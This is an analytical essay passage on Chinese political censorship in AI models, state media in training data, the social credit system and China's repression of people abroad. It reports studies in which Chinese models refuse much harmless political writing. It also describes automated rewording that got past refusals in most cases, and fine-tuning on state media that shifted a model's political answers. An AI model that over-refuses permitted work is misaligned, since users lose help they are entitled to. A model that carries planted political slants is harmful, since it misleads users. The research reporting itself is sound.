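The best-known research on Chinese censorship is older than these models and concerns social media. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that even harsh criticism of the government often stayed online. Censors were much more likely to remove posts connected with collective action, such as protests or strikes. One explanation is that leaders learn about grievances and corrupt officials from criticism, but citizens who see a call to organise learn that others may join them.

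If models follow the same pattern, that would suggest the state's priorities have carried over into AI. Qiu and colleagues think R1's evasions fit this pattern, but they group criticism of leaders with calls for collective action, so their results can't show which matters more. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate the two.

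They wrote 216 requests from an imaginary citizen about 18 policies, such as pension reform and election procedures. Half asked for help organising something peaceful and lawful, such as a petition or a one-day strike. The other half asked for help with research and writing that the citizen would do alone. Within each half, equal numbers of requests supported and opposed the government. Every request came in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, with only the names of the places and the government changed.

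The table shows the percentage of English-language requests that four Chinese and four American models refused. Each request appears twice, once under its setting and once under its type.

| Requests | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1 | 22.9 |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5 | 0.3 |
| Help to organise | 59.7 | 15.0 |
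| Help with solitary research or writing | 32.6 | 0.5 |

Changing the setting of a request from a foreign country to China raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 62 percentage points. Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels for petitions in Chinese cities.

Asking for help to organise raised refusals by 27 percentage points, and opposing the government raised them by 15. The Chinese models refused 54 per cent of requests to organise in the government's favour, compared with 42 per cent of requests to criticise it without organising. This agrees with King, Pan and Roberts, and is hard to explain if the models simply protect the government from criticism. Organising in itself was not the main reason for refusals either, because the difference was only 8 points for non-political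 events such as a charity book drive.

The Chinese models let through rather little political criticism, at least in English, whereas the social media censors that King, Pan and Roberts described let through a lot. The 42 per cent is an average over all three settings, and the rate for China must be much higher. Even if the models refused every request to organise in China, their overall refusal rate of 86 per cent for China means that they also refused at least 72 per cent of the requests for solitary research or writing about the country.

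Liu and colleagues also expected the effect of organising to be strongest for China, where it could threaten the Party. Their totals imply that it was little stronger there, if at all. The effect was at most 28 points for requests set in China, so it must have averaged at least 27 in the other two settings. This is partly because refusals about China were already close to the maximum. But the Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests that involved political organising in places where it could do the Party no harm.

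The models refuse much harmless writing even though they can distinguish it from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four Chinese models correctly classified solitary criticism 95 per cent of the time. The refusals may occur because a company risks punishment for a forbidden answer and loses less from an unnecessary refusal. Local officials in Xinjiang faced a similar incentive when they detained more people than planned. General safety training or the training data could also be responsible, and the experiment can't distinguish between these causes.

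Liu and colleagues argue that such broad refusals hurt the government, because it loses the information that tolerated criticism provides. This is true of public criticism, but a chatbot's operator can record questions the model refuses to answer. Officials with access to those records could learn about grievances without letting other citizens see them.

In the Chinese-language experiment, the effect for organising was similar, at 29 points, but the gap between China and foreign countries shrank to about 20 points. About 23 per cent of the Chinese answers deflected the request without openly refusing, compared with 2 per cent of the English ones. AI systems classified the answers in both languages and people checked a sample, but Liu and colleagues still call the Chinese-language classifications preliminary.

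The American models' results do not support the paper's title well. Nearly all their refusals concerned requests to organise in China, of which they refused about 45 per cent. They refused almost no requests for solitary writing, critical or otherwise. They therefore fit King, Pan and Roberts's pattern better than the Chinese models do, although the Party does not regulate them. Perhaps their training makes them cautious about activities that could endanger a user in China. Whatever the reason, a model can treat organising more strictly than criticism without instruction from a state that fears protest.

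### Chinese state text in Western models

American models also learn from Chinese state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public collection of training text for passages that matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 per cent of the total, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so much of this text had spread elsewhere on the web.

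They gave Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, additional training on such text to see whether it would change the model's answers. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original's almost 80 per cent of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the retrained version answered no and cited the "people's democracy". Training on other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect.

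Developers of commercial models don't publish their training data, so the evidence about these models is less direct. Several could complete distinctive phrases from state media, which suggests that their training data included those phrases. GPT-3.5 also gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English, though some of that difference could come from the views of ordinary Chinese writers. Waight and colleagues think the state's influence has so far been indirect and probably unintentional, but they worry that governments will start to seek such influence.

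State media can also reach users through chatbots that search the web. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found no general preference for state media in seven AI systems after adjusting for each outlet's traffic. But questions in Mandarin produced 2.5 times as many citations of Chinese state-controlled outlets as questions in English. Some increase is natural, since Mandarin speakers need sources in Mandarin. The problem may be worse in languages with little text online. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media account for up to 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur.

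*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026) found that models' judgements of political figures vary with both the region where the model was developed and the language of the question, and that the causes are hard to separate. This makes it harder to treat political bias in a model as proof of a government's intentions. Still, the Chinese government requires political restrictions by law and blocks at least one major foreign alternative, whereas an American user who dislikes one model's politics can try another.

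### How far the rules support the forecast

The rules are good evidence for the domestic prediction. Within a year of ChatGPT's launch, the government had extended its control of political speech to a new technology and made the industry responsible for enforcing it. It would be surprising if the government exempted more capable systems. But controlling what a model says is different from using AI to find dissidents, as the government Amodei imagines would. A model that refuses to draft a petition only makes organising a little harder. Censorship of accounts suggests that companies can connect sensitive questions with particular users, but none of these studies shows the police using chatbots to identify dissidents.

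The restrictions can often be bypassed, which matters for the permanence prediction. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues used software to reword requests that Chinese models had refused in English. With up to 64 attempts per request, the software got a compliant answer in 74.5 per cent of cases. Most users would not go to that trouble, and censorship can work well enough by making information inconvenient to obtain. But a government that wanted to use AI to make its rule permanent would need much more reliable control over its models.

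The external prediction gets less support. Every copy of an open-weight model includes the restrictions learned in training, so a foreign company that builds on one may censor its own customers without knowing it. This could happen even if nobody in Beijing planned it.

In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's legislature, put ten questions about the island's status to 17 models and marked the answers by whether they acknowledged its sovereignty. DeepSeek's chat model passed five questions in Chinese but only one in English, and two other Chinese models also did slightly worse in English. Ko takes this as a sign that developers deliberately aim propaganda at foreigners. A simpler explanation is that the Chinese questions used traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and may have led the models to draw on Taiwanese writing. With only ten questions,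 the smaller differences could also be due to chance.

The wording of the rules is better evidence of officials' motives than the behaviour of the models, because officials wrote the rules and companies had to guess how to apply them. Article 17 singles out services that could mobilise people, as we would expect if leaders fear protest. Article 4's ban on harming the nation's image is harder to explain by fear of protest, because it covers much speech that could never lead to one.

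## What is the social credit system, and is it evidence?

China's social credit system is a loose collection of blacklists, company ratings and local points schemes, run by different bodies. It does not give every citizen a score, although that is the most familiar story about Chinese digital repression outside China. In the usual version, an AI system combines camera footage, shopping and internet activity into one number, which decides who may travel, borrow money or get a good job. If this score existed, it would be the nearest thing today to the AI that race proponents fear, which would assess everyone for loyalty. Parts of the real system are harsh enough that they may still be evidence about the Party.

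### What the system consists of

Social credit began mainly as a response to fraud and bad debt. The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* traces the first experiments to about 25 years ago, when counterfeit goods flooded the market and chains of unpaid loans threatened the financial system. The word "social" replaced "national" in 2002 to indicate that society would build the system instead of the government. It did not refer to people's social behaviour.

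The main plan is the State Council's *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014). Much of it concerns ordinary commercial problems, such as unsafe food, unpaid wages and tax evasion. It also directs officials to keep their promises and orders files on civil servants' honesty. But it also calls for credit records on every person in the country and credit rankings for people in many professions, including lawyers, teachers and journalists. It proposes rating internet users' online behaviour and blacklisting people for "rumourmongering" as well as fraud. Agencies were to share their records so that "those breaking trust meet with difficulty at every step".

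The component with the most serious consequences for individuals is a blacklist run by the courts. The Supreme People's Court launched it in 2013, before the outline, to pressure people who refuse to obey court rulings, for example by not paying a debt. *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026) reports that the court publishes defaulters' names and partly obscured identity numbers, and that transport authorities and banks help to stop them buying luxury goods or tickets for planes and high-speed trains. The restrictions can also cover home renovations and expensive private schools for defaulters' children, according to Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, in *Far From a Panopticon, Social Credit Focuses on Legal Violations* (China Brief, 2021). About nine million people were on the list in 2024.

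When a debtor surnamed Gu, from Jiangsu province, did not comply with a judgment against him, the court restricted his spending, which barred him from planes and high-speed trains. He bought tickets anyway and made 25 trips abroad, including to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Because his own bank account was frozen, he linked his parents-in-law's bank cards to the payment app WeChat and made more than 100 transfers of over 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) each. The courts eventually convicted him of refusing to comply with the judgment. The Supreme People's Court publicised the case as a warning, but it also suggests that the travel ban has considerable gaps.

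Few cases end in a conviction. Chinese courts held 4,461 people criminally responsible for defying rulings in 2025, or about one for every 500 new entries on the blacklist. Debtors normally get off the list by paying, after which the court tells the other agencies to restore their credit. etnet's *最高法：2025年新納入失信名單233.98萬人次，連續兩年下降* reports Supreme People's Court figures of 2.34 million additions and 2.67 million restorations for 2025, though these may count the same person more than once. The Supreme People's Court claims that pressure from the list has led 18.65 million debtors to pay since it began, but some of them would presumably have paid anyway.

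According to China Brief, some people have reported that they were blacklisted without being notified first, or that they could not get off the list when they qualified for removal. The list is meant only for people who can comply but refuse, so the courts have to distinguish them from people who have no money. China has no nationwide personal bankruptcy system, so people who can't pay generally have no legal way to clear their debts. According to The Business Times' *China’s bad consumer debt cleanup falters, spooking investors*, as many as 100 million people were behind on payments at the end of 2025. The penalties can also be disproportionate. Courts have blacklisted companies for not paying fines of just 500 yuan, about $70, and barred their executives from flying or leaving the country.

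Regulators run a separate set of blacklists for serious violations in their own fields, such as selling substandard medicine or dumping pollutants. Officials add the violators by hand. Other agencies can then deny a blacklisted company permits or subsidies, even though it broke none of their rules.

They also grade companies on their general compliance with the law, using licences, inspection results and past penalties. The grade mainly affects how closely inspectors watch a company. Under the *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status*, which the State Council issued in March 2026, the grades run from A to D, and regulators must update them at least once a year. The rules must be public, and companies can appeal. The grades don't seem to measure favour with the Party very well. Alibaba, the e-commerce company, had the highest possible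 score in its home province of Zhejiang during the government's crackdown on technology firms.

The schemes closest to the popular image of social credit come from city governments. In Rongcheng, a small city in Shandong province, residents could lose points for littering or jaywalking. Suining, in Jiangsu, reportedly deducted points for online comments and for petitioning the government with formal complaints. Such schemes were never common. Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas counted 19 among about 330 cities, according to SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*.

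Liu and Rona-Tas studied one of these schemes, in a city of a million people that they call "Meritown", by analysing its rules and interviewing more than 100 residents and officials. Every adult there starts with 1,000 points, and 389 rules add to or subtract from the total. Some of the data comes from banks and the traffic police, but neighbourhood and village staff report everyday behaviour, such as how people dispose of their rubbish. Residents with top scores get discounts on heating, while the police monitor those in the lowest class, D.

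Meritown lists 71 severe offences that immediately lower a person's class. A quarter of them are political, more than in any other category. Two thirds of the political offences involve petitioning, which is legal, though local officials often discourage it. The scheme also scores government employees in more detail than ordinary residents, penalising them even for playing cards at work. Like the police app in Xinjiang, it helps superiors watch their staff.

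The last component, Sesame Credit, is private. Ant Financial, an Alibaba affiliate, launched it in 2015 to estimate whether people without a borrowing history would repay loans. It was the most automated of the schemes and calculated a three-digit score from customers' shopping habits and other data, with 5 per cent of the score based on their friends' scores. Customers joined voluntarily, and a high score brought them perks. The central bank refused Ant an official credit licence in 2017, partly because Alibaba acted as credit assessor, lender and marketplace at once. The central bank runs its own register of loans for lenders to consult, much like credit bureaus elsewhere.

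### How the single score became famous

The belief in a single score had some basis in fact. The outline's ambitions were sweeping, and even the state magazine Beijing Review called the plan a "national social assessment system" in *Credit Will Speak* (Yin 2014). Sesame Credit then did use an algorithm to score individuals, and one Ant executive suggested that someone who bought beer might be less trustworthy than someone who bought nappies. Daum thinks that early accounts confused the private scores with government regulation, and confused law enforcement with a propaganda campaign that urged people to be honest. Companies' exaggerated claims for their algorithms probably added to the confusion.

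Nonprofit Quarterly (2017), drawing on an article in Wired UK, reported that China would start rating its citizens' trustworthiness in 2020 with a national "trust score". China Law & Policy's *What’s the T on China’s Social Credit System?* (2018) noted that Western journalists were comparing the system to the science-fiction series *Black Mirror*. The story also reached European parliaments and online commentary. Vincent Brussee, then an analyst at MERICS, a German research institute on China, quotes one claim that "if your score drops to 950, you will be subject to re-education". The Spectator recounted that Chinese internet users mocked such reports with posts like "-278 points: Immediate execution".

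Daum and Brussee have done much to correct the story. Brussee, in *China's social credit score* (2022), describes a fragmented system that relies little on digital technology and deals mostly with businesses. These corrections are hard to dismiss as sympathy for Beijing, which had sanctioned Brussee's institute the year before. But the two differ on whether high-level documents on social credit mention a score. Daum wrote on Verfassungsblog that neither the outline nor any other such document does. Brussee cites a State Council document from late 2016 that proposed to "explore the establishment of a personal integrity score management system". If Brussee is right, the central government considered personal scores, though it didn't commit to a national one.

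The myth has also influenced AI policy. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed to ban public authorities from using AI for general social scoring. According to Brussee's *China's digital paradox*, the proposal appears to owe something to Western portrayals of China's system as the beginning of an AI dystopia. China later joined a UN pledge against using AI for social scoring. A ban may be sensible in Europe anyway, but the Chinese system was a poor example of the danger because it relied mostly on people rather than AI. Proponents of an AI race don't necessarily depend on the myth. Aschenbrenner, for example, leaves social credit out of his list of reminders about the Party, so correcting the myth doesn't weaken that list.

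### What has changed since 2019

The central government has since restricted the local schemes. In 2019 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, ordered cities to use points only for rewards, not penalties. Some cities nevertheless used social credit during the Covid pandemic to punish people who refused to wear masks or take tests. Meritown, for example, deducted 10 points for not wearing a mask and awarded up to 100 for helping with disease control. In December 2020 the State Council limited blacklists to serious offences, such as endangering public health, defying a court or refusing national defence duties.

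Chinese critics contributed to this change. Legal scholars objected that the blacklists restricted people's rights without justification, and that eating on the subway had nothing to do with credit. Official media also criticised some of the schemes. Rongcheng made its scheme voluntary and limited it to rewards. German journalists who visited in 2024 found that residents no longer cared about collecting points.

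National social credit legislation has stalled. The government published a draft law in late 2022 that left the basic concepts undefined. In January 2026, NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed it as not enacted. The law is also missing from the State Council's legislative plan for that year, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan*. The legislature has a separate plan, so this absence does not prove that the government has dropped the law.

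The system is still growing, however, especially for companies. In March 2025 the Party and the government jointly issued 23 measures to improve it. These still did not create a universal score (Table.Media, *Social Credit System*, 2025), but they toughened the penalties for seriously dishonest businesses, which can lose access to government funds, tax breaks and the securities market (Interesse, *China’s Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses*). The company-rating plan of March 2026 standardises the system further. It orders regulators to clean up unauthorised local ratings of companies by the end of 2026 and encourages online platforms to act jointly against untrustworthy businesses.

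### Do people in China approve?

Surveys suggest that many Chinese people approve of the social credit system. Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German political foundation, cites a 2018 MERICS study that found a high degree of public approval. This is plausible in a country where fraud is common and a creditor may struggle to collect a debt even after winning in court. But people who live under censorship may hide their objections from a pollster. Censorship may also keep them from hearing about abuses, so even sincere approval may be poorly informed.

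A survey can reduce the first problem with a list experiment. One group of respondents sees several harmless statements and says how many they agree with, without saying which. A second group does the same with a sensitive statement added to the list. The difference between the groups' averages is an estimate of the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody has to reveal their own view. This doesn't help with the second problem, because people can't object to abuses they have never heard of.

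Fear may distort answers about social credit less than answers about Xi, since Chinese lawyers and official media criticised the local schemes openly. But it is hard to know what respondents thought they were approving. The China Story reports that when researchers asked local officials in 2019 what the social credit system was, one answered, "I really can't figure it out", and asked the researchers to explain. A respondent might like Sesame Credit's perks, or want the courts to catch debtors, without wanting the government to score petitioners. The approval is therefore weak evidence that people would accept political surveillance, but it suggests that the Party could expand its use of personal data with little resistance if it presented this as a way to fight fraud.

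### What remains as evidence

Even without the myth, the court blacklist is evidence that the state will use shared data to restrict millions of people's daily lives, with little concern for proportion or due process. Its purpose is less unusual, since courts everywhere need a way to enforce their judgments. People do not seem to be put on it for political disloyalty. As Daum puts it, social credit is no better or worse than the laws it enforces, so it would become more repressive if the Party used it to enforce more laws on speech or culture.

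The city schemes are better evidence of political control. Local officials who could write their own rules punished people for petitioning, and they quickly adapted the schemes to a new purpose during the pandemic. This gives some support to the prediction about how China would use superintelligent AI at home. But few cities had anything like these schemes, which penalised what people did rather than automatically testing their loyalty. Neighbourhood staff also reported much of the behaviour by hand.

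This evidence does little to support the permanence prediction. After more than two decades, agencies still did not share data properly, partly because their standards and interests differed. Better AI could probably reconcile incompatible records, but it would not by itself make rival agencies cooperate.

Race proponents could reasonably reply that the plan's ambition matters more than what became of it. The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in China Leadership Monitor that the 2014 outline made the government's "intent and ambition" clear. The outline includes proposals to rate internet users and blacklist rumourmongers, so it is hard to read as only an anti-fraud measure. *Trust is good, control is better*, a Leiden University dissertation, finds that the Party's technological vision often clashed with what officials managed to implement. Powerful AI might give officials some of the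 competence they lacked.

Still, the outline did not propose a single score, and predictions of one for 2020 were wrong. The central government ordered cities to stop using points as penalties, so the city schemes did not fail only because officials were incompetent. It would be unlikely to give that order if it wanted to score everyone and lacked only the technology. The outline is good evidence that the leadership wanted much more information about people and more power to punish them, but it does not show whether they wanted these out of fear or for their own sake.

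The retreat from scoring is not good evidence of restraint either. Brussee argues that the authorities have little reason to score a whole population, most of which is well behaved, when they can suppress dissidents more efficiently with covert tools. DigiChina's *China's 'Social Credit System' Isn't What It Sometimes Seems* also points to "much more targeted and scary tools" for dealing with separatism and subversion, and the police systems in Xinjiang are an example. But this argument rests on efficiency, so if superintelligence made it easy to watch everyone closely, the Party would lose one of its main reasons for not doing so.

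## What does China's repression of people abroad show?

The Party's current behaviour in other countries helps us judge whether it would use superintelligence to control them. Aschenbrenner's list mentions police visits to the families of people who protest overseas, but Chinese officials have done much more than that in places where they have no legal authority. Transnational repression means a state's intimidation, pursuit or punishment of people who live outside its borders. Many governments practise it, and China appears to do so more than any other. The implications for foreigners depend largely on whom the Party pursues.

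### How the Party reaches people abroad

Chinese police can't arrest an activist in Paris, but they can put pressure on him by visiting his parents in Beijing. In May 2024 Jiang Shengda, an artist who had moved to France, was about to address a demonstration during Xi's state visit when his mother rang. He guessed that the police had made her call and didn't answer. He later learned that officers had warned his father that it would be difficult for them to handle if Jiang embarrassed "the big leader". Jiang told ICIJ that some members of his group gave up activism after similar pressure on their families.

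ICIJ interviewed Jiang for China Targets, its 2025 investigation of China's repression abroad. It also reviewed a 2013 slide presentation for domestic security police in a Xinjiang county, which lists 18 ways to control "key individuals", meaning people the police consider a political threat. One is the "emotional influence of kinship". Another, "cutting off oxygen", means reducing a person's income and controlling their bank accounts. ICIJ found that officers had used similar methods on people abroad. The slides come from a single county, and police could think of pressuring relatives without them, but the resemblance suggests that the police treat activists abroad much as they treat activists in China.

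The state also uses relatives to reach fugitives. In 2014 it launched Operation Fox Hunt to bring back people wanted for financial crimes, and a year later it made this part of a broader campaign, Sky Net. ICIJ's *China relied on extrajudicial means to force thousands of fugitives to repatriate* reports that one Shanghai police officer compared a fugitive to a kite whose string, family and friends, stays in China. Safeguard Defenders, a campaign group based in Spain, found that officials rarely used formal extradition and instead pressured relatives, sent agents abroad to intimidate targets, or kidnapped them. By using what they call "persuasion" to return, officials avoid foreign courts, which may refuse to extradite people who could face violence or an unfair trial.

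Some of this persuasion involved unofficial police stations. Safeguard Defenders' *Patrol and Persuade* (2022) counted at least 102 stations in 53 countries, based on statements by Chinese officials, police and state media. These sources are good evidence that the stations existed but poor evidence of what each one did. The group links the stations to at least two attempts to persuade Fox Hunt targets to return to China. Beijing describes the stations as volunteer centres that help Chinese citizens renew documents.

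The same office can both provide routine services and help China find its critics abroad. In May 2026 a jury in Brooklyn convicted Lu Jianwang, a US citizen, of acting as an unregistered Chinese agent after he helped open a station in Manhattan's Chinatown. Prosecutors said he began by helping people renew driving licences, which is itself a crime if done for a foreign government without telling the American authorities. They also said he helped China locate a pro-democracy activist in California, though they did not allege that anyone harmed the activist (NDTV's *US Jury Finds 'Chinese Agent' Guilty Of Running 'Secret Police Station'*). His lawyer said, "This is license renewal" (Gokmen, 2026, *US citizen convicted of operating 'police station' for China in New York*).

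China also gets help from foreign police through Interpol, which circulates "red notices" asking member countries to arrest people provisionally. Interpol's rules forbid political use of the system. ICIJ examined nearly 50 people whom China had pursued this way and found recurring problems, including weak evidence and the arrest of relatives to pressure the target. Interpol publishes only a small fraction of its notices, so outsiders can't tell how typical these cases are.

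Hong Kong's police act more openly. On Christmas Eve 2024 they announced warrants for six exiled activists. One was Carmen Lau, a former district councillor who lives near London, and the police offered about $130,000 for her capture. They later took in two of her aunts and an uncle for questioning. Five of Lau's neighbours received anonymous letters encouraging them to hand her over to the Chinese embassy. Hong Kong's government denied sending the letters.

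Online harassment is harder to trace. Su Yutong, a Chinese journalist in Germany, told ICIJ that someone had used her name to make false bomb threats and published her phone number in a channel for people seeking prostitutes. She suspects people hired by the Chinese government, but German police have made no arrests.

AI companies have recently supplied another kind of evidence, because some people who do this work use their chatbots. In February 2026 OpenAI described a ChatGPT user whom it linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked the model to edit reports on "cyber special operations", which described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. According to the reports, staff posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident in one operation, and spread false news of a dissident's death in another. Rumours of such a death had circulated in 2023. The user may have exaggerated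 to impress superiors, and the link to law enforcement is OpenAI's own judgement. If the reports are roughly accurate, the campaign needed a lot of labour, like the one in Xinjiang, and ChatGPT helped mainly with the paperwork.

### A case in London

A British trial in 2026 produced unusually detailed evidence. Bill Yuen, a retired Hong Kong police superintendent, was office manager at the Hong Kong Economic and Trade Office, which represents the city's government in London. He gave orders to Peter Wai, an officer in Britain's Border Force who also ran a private security company. Wai searched the British interior ministry's computer system for people of interest to the Hong Kong authorities (CNA's *Two UK-Chinese dual nationals convicted in dissident spying case*). He was paid from a trade office account.

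One of their targets was Nathan Law, a former Hong Kong legislator with a bounty on his head. Messages on Yuen's phone showed surveillance of Law as early as 2021, and one operation obtained photographs of him. The men referred to activists as "cockroaches". Yuen also told Wai to pay special attention to members of Parliament and government employees. In 2023 he named Iain Duncan Smith, a Conservative MP who co-chairs the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China, an international group of legislators critical of Beijing.

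The police uncovered the operation through the case of Monica Kwong, who wasn't a dissident. Her former employer, a businesswoman in Beijing, had accused her of a £16 million fraud, which Kwong said was a set-up. In May 2024 counterterrorism officers stopped a group as it tried to break into Kwong's home in northern England. They arrested the employer, Wai and two other retired Hong Kong police officers there, according to WHIO's *UK border official and former Hong Kong cop convicted*. Investigators then worked out from the men's messages what Yuen had been asking Wai to do.

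On 7 May 2026 the jury convicted both men of assisting a foreign intelligence service. The court sentenced Yuen to eight years in prison and Wai to ten (Mok (2026), in *UK court jails 2 Hongkongers tied to trade office*). But the jurors could not agree on whether the men had also committed foreign interference by forcing their way into Kwong's home for the Hong Kong authorities, and prosecutors did not seek a retrial. The convictions are therefore strong evidence of spying on exiles but much weaker evidence that officials would order a break-in. The prosecutor said the work was for Hong Kong and "ultimately" China (The Straits Times, in *Two men found guilty of spying on Hong Kong dissidents in UK*), but little of the published evidence identifies anyone above Yuen who gave orders. The Chinese embassy accused Britain of fabricating the charges, and after the sentencing it condemned "slander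 and suppression against Chinese citizens" (Li (2026), in *Chinese embassy in UK decries jailing of 2 Hongkongers for spying*).

### What the counts measure

Freedom House, an American human rights group, keeps the most comprehensive international database of governments' repression of people abroad. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) reports 1,375 incidents of physical repression by at least 54 governments from 2014 to 2025, including assaults, detentions and unlawful deportations. China was responsible for 319 of them, or 23 per cent, followed by Turkey with 160 and Russia with 100, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Transnational Repression” and U.S. Policy* (2026).

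Freedom House's *Ten Findings from Ten Years of Data on Transnational Repression* put China's total a year earlier at 272. Most of the increase probably comes from one event in February 2025, when Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men to China after holding them in immigration detention for more than a decade. Freedom House seems to count each man as an incident. That is a fair way to count victims, but it can make one deportation flight look like a much wider campaign.

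The database leaves out threats to relatives, hacking and online smears, because individual cases are hard to count. China relies heavily on these methods, so the figures may understate its activity more than that of a government that prefers kidnapping. Freedom House depends on media and civil society reports and thinks it captures only a small fraction of cases. Exiles with active organisations abroad, such as the Uyghurs, are presumably more likely to appear in those reports.

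ICIJ's investigation covers some of what is missing. Its reporters and their media partners interviewed 105 people in 23 countries whom the Chinese authorities had targeted. Half said that police or state security officers had harassed their relatives. Sixty believed that someone had followed or spied on them, 27 described online smear campaigns, and 22 reported physical threats or assaults by civilian supporters of the Party. The data team checked these accounts against recordings, messages and other documents the interviewees provided. But ICIJ sought out people who had been targeted, so its figures don't measure how common targeting is among Chinese people abroad. Someone in Lau's position could also easily suspect a stranger wrongly, and a reporter would find that suspicion hard to check.

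The largest number comes from the Party's own anti-corruption commission, which recorded 12,292 "successful apprehensions" abroad between 2014 and 2023. Safeguard Defenders says the vast majority were forced returns by illicit means. This may be right, since the government attributed most returns from 2015 to 2018 to persuasion, but the group has examined far fewer cases individually. One of its reports covers 283 people and another maps 80 attempts, about half of them successful. Safeguard Defenders took many of the stories from Chinese propaganda. Officials have little reason to invent illegal police work abroad, but they have a strong incentive to exaggerate how many people they caught.

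Most of these fugitives probably aren't dissidents, either. The state newspaper China Daily reports that China repatriated 782 corruption fugitives from January to November 2025, including 61 former Party members or officials (Yang (2026), in *Campaign to bring back graft fugitives bears fruit*). The two fugitives it names were business people. Some of the 782 may well be guilty, but a Chinese accusation isn't good evidence of that, and guilt wouldn't make it legal to kidnap them or threaten their families.

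### Does the Party leave foreigners alone?

Nearly everyone in these counts is a Chinese citizen, an emigrant or a member of a minority from China. This makes the campaign look like domestic security carried across borders, but the pattern is partly due to how researchers define the problem. Freedom House defines transnational repression as something a state does to people with a national connection to it. A count based on that definition can't show that the Party leaves other people alone, so evidence about foreigners has to come from other sources.

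Hong Kong's 2020 national security law is better evidence of what the Party claims a right to do than of what it usually does. Article 38 applies the law to offences committed outside Hong Kong by people who are not permanent residents. If the article is read literally, an American who campaigns in Washington for sanctions on Hong Kong could be breaking the law. In 2022 the Hong Kong authorities threatened Benedict Rogers, the British head of the campaign group Hong Kong Watch, with prosecution over its website. They have used bounties more narrowly, against people with ties to Hong Kong, although some of those people, such as Joey Siu, are US citizens.

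The Party has more effective ways to pressure foreigners who want something from China. In 2019 Daryl Morey, then general manager of the Houston Rockets basketball team, tweeted support for Hong Kong's protesters, and Chinese state television stopped showing NBA games. A government is entitled to decide what its own broadcaster shows, but this decision was plainly meant to make foreigners careful about what they said to other foreigners.

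Universities are exposed to Chinese pressure because many recruit students in China. The BBC and The Guardian reported in 2025 that state security officers had questioned a Sheffield Hallam University employee in China about the university's research on Uyghur forced labour. The university later told Laura Murphy, the American professor leading the research, to stop. It blamed a complex set of circumstances, including insurance problems, then reversed the decision and apologised. The officers could put pressure on a colleague in China, although nobody threatened Murphy's own relatives.

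Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat, had no such protection. China detained him from 2018 to 2021, apparently in retaliation for Canada's arrest of a Huawei executive. His treatment doesn't fit the domestic explanation, because China was using a foreigner to pressure a foreign government over a matter unrelated to dissent.

The Party also tries to limit criticism in international bodies. ICIJ identified 59 Chinese organisations at the United Nations that were nominally independent but had close ties to the state or repeated its positions. Chinese groups' appearances on the Human Rights Council's speakers' lists rose more than twentyfold between 2018 and 2024. Some groups took up speaking time that critics could have used, and some watched and intimidated activists. After ICIJ published its investigation, people posing as its reporters asked journalists, human rights advocates and Taiwanese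 officials for sensitive information (ICIJ (2026)).

Influence operations aimed at foreign voters have less to do with domestic security, because most of their intended audience has no connection with China. The best known is Spamouflage, a network of fake accounts that has operated on dozens of websites. In 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook, removed about 7,700 accounts and linked the network to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The network posted heavily but attracted few genuine readers. Before the 2024 US election, some of its accounts posed as American voters and criticised both main presidential candidates. American intelligence officials concluded that China was not trying to decide the presidential race but did try to influence some races for Congress, especially by opposing candidates it considered hostile on issues such as Taiwan.

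China has also tried to influence elections abroad through voters and candidates in the diaspora. A Canadian public inquiry led by the judge Marie-Josée Hogue examined foreign interference in the 2019 and 2021 elections, and named China as the most active state. It found that interference had not changed which party formed the government, but may have affected the result in a few constituencies. The user in OpenAI's February report asked ChatGPT to plan a similar effort in Japan, a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become prime minister, but the model refused.

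Most of these operations are about China. The Party wants foreigners to stop criticising its rule, stay out of its disputes, or choose politicians who will. This falls short of governing them, and the Party mostly leaves alone foreigners who take no interest in China. But the subjects it treats as China's business include Taiwan, whose 23 million people it regards as Chinese and has never ruled, and they could include almost any foreign policy that a powerful China found inconvenient. If the Party could reliably punish foreign politicians for opposing it on those subjects, their countries would lose a good deal of independence without being invaded.

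### Who buys Chinese surveillance systems?

Chinese companies sell cameras, facial recognition and police command centres to governments around the world. The buying government does the watching, so these sales should be considered separately from China's own repression of people abroad, though race proponents sometimes treat them as the spread of the Party's system. Sheena Greitens, in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020), counted more than 80 countries that had adopted Chinese surveillance and public security platforms. The buyers included democracies, and many wanted help with ordinary problems such as crime.

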